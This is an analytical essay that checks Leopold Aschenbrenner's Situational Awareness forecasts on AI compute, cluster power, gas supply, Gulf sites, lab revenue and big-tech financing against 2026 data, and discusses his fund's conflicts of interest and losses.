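Anthropic has not been short of computing power. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Kaplan credits better algorithms for the modest size of the runs. He still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*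 (2026) also reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run.

This fits Aschenbrenner's point that developers need a cluster for much more than the final training run. But it weakens the link between his table and AI progress, because if algorithms can do this much, a lab has less reason to use 100 million H100-equivalents for one model.

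Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs with the most AI computing power had less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 10–15%, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents across all its sites and uses. More than half of the total went to smaller developers, cloud customers, and systems such as those that choose what people see on Instagram.

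Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to take a growing share, and they are. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 1.9 GW in 2025, and the company forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. That could exceed the 10 GW his table lists for 2028, but OpenAI's capacity would be spread across many sites and mostly not used for a single training run.

The growing share also limits how long the trend can last. Once the leading labs have most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as total supply. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require total AI capex to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, which Aschenbrenner's later investment figures also depend on.

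### Power per chip

Aschenbrenner assumes 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent in every row of his table, which is about right for 2026. Colossus 2 uses 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the computing hardware, or about 1.2 with Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling.

Aschenbrenner's figure for power per H100-equivalent will probably be too high by 2030. Berg and Ho estimated that a US government project could gather 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and run them on 7.4 GW, or about 0.27 kilowatts each. Their estimate isn't directly comparable with Aschenbrenner's because it assumes 40% utilization. Without that assumption, it comes to about 0.69 kilowatts each. Hyperion's projected chips, two years later, need 0.39 kilowatts each, or about 0.47 with cooling.

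If each H100-equivalent drew 0.47 kilowatts, the 2030 cluster's 100 million H100-equivalents would draw 47 GW, about 10% of US electricity production by Aschenbrenner's comparison. He expected developers to use any savings to buy more computing, so he might reply that they would still use 100 GW and get about 210 million H100-equivalents.

But then the cost no longer fits. Aschenbrenner let the price of an H100-equivalent fall about sixfold by 2030 while holding its power use constant, so his 100 GW cluster costs only about $10 billion per gigawatt. Colossus 2 and Hyperion come to roughly $27–32 billion per gigawatt with cooling included:

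$$100\ \text{GW} \times \$27\text{–}32\ \text{billion per GW} \approx \$2.7\text{–}3.2\ \text{trillion}$$

At Hyperion's projected prices, $1 trillion would instead buy about 67 million H100-equivalents drawing 32 GW. A trillion-dollar cluster could therefore run on less than 7% of US electricity production. Using over 20%, as forecast, would take a cluster costing about three times as much.

### Three different electricity shares

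People often misread Aschenbrenner's percentages, for the 2030 cluster and for AI worldwide, as AI's share of US electricity use.

His worldwide figure of 5% for 2026 equals about 24 GW of continuous power. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At OpenAI's average of about 1.1 kilowatts each, those chips would need 22 GW. Chips sold in 2026 add to that, so 5% was probably too low as an estimate of power capacity. Actual consumption is lower, because AI data centers use on average 60–80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

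The best-known official estimate of US data center electricity use includes data centers that do no AI work. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that all US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity, and projected a share of 6.7–12% for 2028. In April 2025, the International Energy Agency's main projection for all data centers worldwide was about 945 TWh in 2030. Aschenbrenner's forecast for that year has AI alone using the equivalent of 100% of US electricity production worldwide, or about 4,250 TWh, more than four times the agency's figure.

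### The natural gas plan

Aschenbrenner thought the United States could power even the 100 GW cluster, mainly with natural gas. When he wrote *Situational Awareness*, the Marcellus and Utica shale around Pennsylvania was producing about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day. He calculates that this could run almost 150 GW of simple generators, or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which use their waste heat to make more electricity. The cluster would need about 1,200 more wells, which forty rigs could drill in ten months if each completed three wells a month.

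Aschenbrenner's estimate of 1,200 wells looks too low on his own numbers. At 0.01 billion cubic feet of gas a day each, they would produce 12 billion, enough for about 50 GW with generators or 83 GW with combined-cycle plants. The full 100 GW would take roughly 1,400 to 2,400 wells, or 12 to 20 months of drilling with the same rigs. That is still manageable, and he expected building the power plants to be harder than supplying the gas. He estimated the plants would cost about $100 billion, or $1,000 per kilowatt, and thought companies could build combined-cycle plants in about two years.

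Both of those figures now look optimistic. Lee and Greenbaum's Goldman Sachs model uses $2,500 per kilowatt for new power plants, which would put the cost of 100 GW at $250 billion. That is still under a tenth of what a 100 GW cluster would cost at current prices. Building the plants in time is a bigger problem than paying for them. By late 2025, makers of large gas turbines had orders to fill until about 2029. Berg and Ho counted 8.8 GW of newly planned gas capacity for 2027, and at that pace 100 GW would take 11 years.

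Aschenbrenner was right about the direction, though, and developers are choosing the solution he recommended. SpaceXAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Meta's full plan for Hyperion calls for ten gas-fired plants totaling more than 7 GW. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the largest proposals are for multi-gigawatt AI campuses with their own off-grid power. These projects are still mostly plans.

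Labor could also run short. Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* notes that the 1.2 GW Abilene site has more than 5,000 workers, and that 100 GW would need about 417,000 at the same ratio. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers.

### Does power run out before chips?

Aschenbrenner called power "probably the single biggest constraint" on supply and expected chips to be a smaller one. TSMC could make about 250,000 wafers a month with its two most advanced processes, and each wafer holds about 35 H100s. A year's output would be about 105 million chips, enough for the whole 2030 cluster if TSMC made nothing else.

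Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published two months after *Situational Awareness*, ranked the constraints similarly but set much lower limits on power. It considered 1–5 GW plausible for a single campus by 2030, and 2–45 GW for a training run spread across the United States. A developer willing to pay for new power stations could exceed these limits by planning three to five years ahead. Its central estimate of the chips available for one training run was 100 million H100-equivalents, the number in Aschenbrenner's 2030 row, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. On these estimates, chip supply could support his cluster, but a single campus would have at most a twentieth of the power he allowed.

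The memory shortage of 2026 complicates this ranking. It has pushed up server prices sharply, and renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more by May than at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. Even a company with enough money cannot make its own memory chips, but it can get around the grid, as SpaceXAI did when it found almost a gigawatt for Colossus 2 in 16 months.

Aschenbrenner expected high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors, to be the main near-term limits on chip production. He thought both would be comparatively easy to expand, which so far looks too optimistic for memory. His ranking of power above chips as a constraint still makes sense for a single enormous site, because 10 GW in one place remains far beyond anything under construction. For the world's total computing capacity, chips and memory now seem to matter at least as much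 as power.

### The Gulf sites

Aschenbrenner feared that American limits on power and permits would drive the most important clusters to the Middle East. A Gulf government could then steal the models, seize the data centers, or use the threat of either as leverage. He compared putting an AGI data center abroad to storing nuclear weapons there.

So far this hasn't happened on the scale he feared. Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 owns and OpenAI will use, had no working AI chips in November 2025. Epoch AI projected that it would have the equivalent of 250,000 H100s in December 2026, less than a quarter of what Colossus 2 already had. The 1 GW Kuwait cluster he cited as a rumor does not appear in Epoch AI's June list, although that list covered only about 26% of the world's AI computing power. North America accounted for 80% of the power in the giant data center proposals Uptime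 Intelligence identified in 2025.

The plans for 2028 strengthen his warning. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have 2 million H100-equivalents by January of that year, nearly twice what Colossus 2 had in August 2026 and more than half of what Epoch then projected for Hyperion. If G42 finishes on schedule, one of the world's largest AI sites will be in the Gulf.

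## Whether AI revenue can pay for the spending

Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to grow fast enough to justify all this building. His argument in Situational Awareness has five steps:

1. Each tenfold increase in AI investment has so far paid for itself. The GPT-4 cluster cost about $500 million, and Microsoft and OpenAI were soon earning billions of dollars a year from AI.
2. AI revenue doubles about every six months. OpenAI's run rate went from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024.
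3. If that continues, a large technology company such as Google, Microsoft or Meta reaches a $100 billion run rate from AI around mid-2026.
4. Once AI is their main source of growth, these companies each invest many hundreds of billions of dollars and borrow on a similar scale.
5. After that, automating office work pays for the rest. White-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, so AI that did even a fraction of their work would cover a trillion-dollar cluster.

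If revenue fell short, he thought national security could still lead the government to fund the project.

A few billion dollars of revenue doesn't show that the GPT-4 cluster paid for itself, because the companies also had to pay for staff, electricity and the chips that served their customers. The six-month doubling time comes from two figures for one company. If revenue kept doubling at that rate from $2 billion in February 2024, it would reach $100 billion in December 2026, about half a year later than Aschenbrenner wrote. To show that $100 billion was plausible, he pointed to the 350 million paid subscribers to Microsoft Office. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would earn $140 billion a year from it.

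Aschenbrenner's one large doubt was how quickly companies would adopt AI. Models short of AGI take a lot of work to fit into a company's routines, so he thought revenue might come late and then jump once AI could work like a remote employee.

### What the labs and the technology companies earn

The leading labs' revenue has roughly kept up with the six-month doubling. The forecasting group AI Futures Project cites Reuters reports that OpenAI's run rate passed $25 billion by the end of February 2026 and that Anthropic's reached about $19 billion soon afterward. According to 凤凰网, Aschenbrenner's November letter put Anthropic at $1 billion in early 2025 and $81 billion in October 2026. The July figure below is a rumor that the venture capitalist David Cahn repeated.

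| Date | Trend from OpenAI's $2 billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $2 billion | $2 billion | – |
| Early 2025 | ~$8 billion | – | $1 billion |
| February–March 2026 | ~$32 billion | over $25 billion | ~$19 billion |
| July 2026 | ~$57 billion | – | ~$60 billion |
| October 2026 | ~$81 billion | – | $81 billion |

OpenAI was slightly behind the trend in February 2026. Anthropic started far below it but had caught up by the summer. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) calculates that the two labs' combined revenue would have to grow about sevenfold to reach $1 trillion, which puts their current total at roughly $140 billion.

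Aschenbrenner's $100 billion milestone was for a large technology company's AI revenue, and cloud revenue is a poor test of it because it includes ordinary storage, databases and websites. The forecast-scoring site AI Prophecy Index uses Microsoft's Azure, which earned over $75 billion in fiscal 2025, and Google Cloud, which had a run rate above $70 billion at the end of 2025. Azure was growing 39% a year by the end of fiscal 2025, and at that pace it would have earned about $104 billion in the year to June 2026. Microsoft missed the milestone unless nearly all of that came from AI or its AI add-ons made up the difference. Adding the AI labs' revenue to the cloud companies' would count some money twice, because the labs rent much of their computing from those companies.

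In March, *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) called revenue Aschenbrenner's "clearest miss", when the most generous figure was $60 billion. One reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad.

The revenue miss matters less than it might seem, because technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers. Aschenbrenner's investment forecast for 2026 came true without the revenue he expected to trigger it, so the companies are relying more on future revenue than his argument required.

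### How much revenue the spending needs

Cahn has tried since 2023 to work out how much AI has to earn. Cahn (2026), in *AI’s $1.5T Question*, starts from the data center revenue that Nvidia is expected to have in the fourth quarter, scaled up to a year. He doubles it to include buildings, power and everything else in a data center that isn't a chip. Then he doubles it again so that the cloud company and the AI company selling the product have a combined margin of 50%. Working back from his total, Nvidia's run rate must be about $375 billion:

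$$\$375\ \text{billion} \times 2 \times 2 = \$1.5\ \text{trillion}$$

He also gets $1.5 trillion by doubling the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expect the largest cloud companies to spend on data centers in 2026. His figure was $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024, $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026.

Each figure is what one year's equipment has to earn over its whole life, so it isn't comparable with a year's revenue. The four figures add up to about $3.1 trillion, or a little over $500 billion a year when spread over six years, the life Alphabet expects from its servers. The two labs' $140 billion is just over a quarter of that. Revenue from other AI products, and from advertising systems that use AI to choose what people see, fills part of the gap.

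The gap has grown in dollars but shrunk relative to revenue. Cahn's requirement in June 2024 was about 176 times OpenAI's annual revenue run rate, which the news site The Information had just put at $3.4 billion. In July 2026 the requirement was 25 times Anthropic's run rate. Cahn finds Anthropic's growth awe-inspiring and thinks AI coding has made it clearer how data centers could earn their money back.

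In June 2024, the month Aschenbrenner published his series, Goldman Sachs published a report questioning whether AI would bring enough benefit to justify the spending. Jim Covello, the bank's head of stock research, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve, and argued that the technology was too expensive for the simple tasks it could do. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in the same report that AI would raise US productivity by only about 0.5% over ten years. Covello's objection depended on what models could do at the time, and the labs' revenue since then is strong evidence against it. Acemoglu's estimate is about the whole economy, and a few companies can earn a lot from AI before it has a visible effect on national productivity.

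Aschenbrenner answers this kind of objection by saying that the boom is "investment-led". A company has to order chips, build the cluster and train a model before it has anything to sell, so revenue always looks too small when spending is growing quickly. The delay explains part of Cahn's gap. Much of the equipment in his 2026 figure has barely started earning, and leaving that figure out lowers his requirement to $1.64 trillion, or about $270 billion a year over six years. That is still about twice the two labs' revenue, or about three times if the equipment lasts only four years.

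Demand also exceeds capacity. Chip rental prices have risen, and Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. But some customers are paying for computing with investors' money. Meta's AI agent, Muse, is very expensive to run, and the company expects to profit from it only after cutting its costs more than tenfold and finding enough revenue. Anthropic's finances are stronger. According to 虎嗅网's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026), Aschenbrenner's letter puts Anthropic's gross margin on inference at 86%, or 42% once training costs are included, and reports positive free cash flow. Aschenbrenner is a large shareholder in Anthropic, but if those figures are right, at least one lab can pay for its computing with revenue from customers.

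### How the companies are paying for it

For now, the largest companies are mostly paying for AI with money from their other businesses, and that money is running out. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had $62.4 billion of combined free cash flow in the year to September 2026, down 70% from $209.1 billion a year earlier. The figure for the year to June was $150.6 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet's was –$9.1 billion, though that included a European Commission fine and the cost of stocking AI chips that it plans to sell.

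Epoch AI had expected roughly this. It found that the cash capex of five companies, these four plus Oracle, had grown about 70% a year since GPT-4's release, while their operating cash flow had grown about 23% a year. On those trends, their combined capex would overtake their operating cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft wouldn't reach it until 2028. Alphabet and Meta had quarters of negative free cash flow sooner than their own trends implied.

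All five companies are still profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a server over its life. But to keep increasing capex, they will have to spend their savings, borrow or sell new shares. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." Companies can also spread the cost by leasing, which commits them to payments much as debt does. At the end of September, Alphabet had $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet started, on top of its purchase commitments.

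The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. Microsoft can keep building when share prices fall because it still has plenty of cash coming in. Falling share prices matter more to companies that need to raise money from outside, and if Epoch AI's trends continue, more companies will soon need to.

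### The forecast of $1 trillion in lab revenue

Aschenbrenner thinks the market badly underestimates AI revenue. In his letter of November 24, he told investors that AI share prices assume only modest growth at the leading labs, according to 信報's *少年AI股神丨對沖基金SA第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to pass a combined run rate of $1 trillion by the end of 2027. By his account, professional investors expect Anthropic to reach $120–200 billion by then.

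Getting from $140 billion in October 2026 to $1 trillion in December 2027 takes growth of about 15% a month:

$$\left(\frac{\$1{,}000\ \text{billion}}{\$140\ \text{billion}}\right)^{1/14} \approx 1.15$$

Anthropic has grown faster than that, averaging about 23% a month since early 2025. But if the rumored $60 billion for July was right, its growth slowed to about 10.5% a month between July and October. If both labs grew at that slower pace, they would reach about $570 billion by the end of 2027. Anthropic would need to grow only 3–7% a month to land in the investors' range, which would be a much sharper slowdown than any so far.

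Aschenbrenner gets to his figure by assuming that AI will speed up AI research, so that about three normal years of progress happen in 2027. He then extends the past relationship between progress and revenue. The simplest version of his model gives $6.3 trillion for the two labs, but he cuts this by about two-thirds, to about $2 trillion, because he still doubts that companies will adopt AI quickly. The size of that cut is largely a matter of judgment. He also concedes that he assumed the curve behind his forecast of automated research at Anthropic rather than fitting it to data.

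Aschenbrenner describes two ways for customers to spend $1 trillion a year on AI. One is for AI to take about 3% of the roughly $30 trillion that white-collar workers earn each year. The other is for 50,000 people to use Claude as heavily as some of Anthropic's own researchers do, at about $20 million a year each. His example of heavy use is his own fund, which was spending on Claude at a rate of about $18 million a year in mid-November. But that was the total for a staff of nearly 30, and he needs slightly more than that from each of the 50,000 people.

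The comparison with wages also assumes that labs can charge for a good part of what their models are worth. Cassidy (2026) points out in *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?* that the optimistic story depends on American companies dominating AI and customers being willing to pay high prices for their best models. According to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), Chinese models that anyone can download were only three to six months behind in mid-2026, at a fraction of the price. If that gap stays small, AI could do a great deal of office work while most of the benefit went to the companies using it rather than to the labs. Anthropic has grown very quickly despite this competition, so many customers will evidently pay more for the best model.

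Investors in data centers need revenue close to Aschenbrenner's number. If companies spend $1 trillion on AI in 2027, they would need another $2 trillion in revenue by Cahn's method. That would bring the total needed since 2023 to about $5.1 trillion, or some $860 billion a year over six years. They would have a year or two after 2027 to reach that level, because the newest equipment would still be coming into use. Growth at Anthropic's slower recent pace could be enough, but the growth professional investors expect probably would not be, unless AI brings in a lot of revenue outside the two labs.

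The $8 trillion in spending he forecasts for 2030 is much harder to pay for. By the same method, the equipment bought that year would have to earn $16 trillion over its life, more than half of what all white-collar workers now earn in a year.

### How people received the forecast, and what he gains from it

Early readers of *Situational Awareness* paid more attention to AGI and China than to the investment tables. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, called it "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read", according to a Fortune profile. An AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken what was "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. Some AI safety researchers felt he had turned their warnings into a sales pitch. The journalist Max Read mocked his graphs in *A new A.I. influencer is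 producing some of the most criminal charts* and described a well-organized publicity campaign that included the launch of an investment firm.

Aschenbrenner probably did repackage other people's ideas, which counts against his originality but not his accuracy. It also makes his early success less surprising. Some of the people who already believed in these trends were planning the clusters, so he was partly reporting their intentions.

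Reviewers who checked the investment numbers have mostly sided with Aschenbrenner. The *two year scorecard* calls the surge in capex his most clearly vindicated claim. Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, finds that Aschenbrenner's method of telling one vivid story with specific dates works well for steady trends such as total capex and badly for politics. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes Stephen Witt writing in the New Yorker that AI infrastructure spending had come to rival the US defense budget, as Aschenbrenner predicted. These reviews cover only the spending so far, and the hardest part of the forecast is still to come.

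The more serious objection is that Aschenbrenner makes money when people believe him. *Situational Awareness LP* (2026) reports that his firm's website dates its founding to September 2024. But he announced the firm when he published the essays, so he had an interest in the forecast from the start. Anthropic is now the fund's largest private investment, worth about 14.8 times what the fund paid, and his wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. His friend Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, sees the fund as proof of Aschenbrenner's sincerity, and a spokesperson told Fortune that almost all of Aschenbrenner's net worth is in it.

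Sincerity doesn't remove Aschenbrenner's bias, but the bias matters more for some claims than others. Anyone can check his 2026 investment figure against company accounts, and it holds up regardless of what he stood to gain. His forecast of $1 trillion in lab revenue deserves more suspicion because it depends on his own model and his choice of how much to allow for slow adoption, and his fund gains directly if investors accept it.

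His fund's results are weak evidence for or against the forecast. It gained 439% in the first half of 2026, according to AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026), and lost 67% in July. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that it had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, so a 30% fall in some of its main holdings wiped out most of its capital. Its banks demanded more collateral, and it had to sell most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel at more than 10% below the market price. About a day later those shares jumped by 15–29%, according to 虎嗅网's *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026). An investor who held the same shares without borrowing could have kept them until the rebound. The large technology companies went on to spend a record amount on data centers that quarter.
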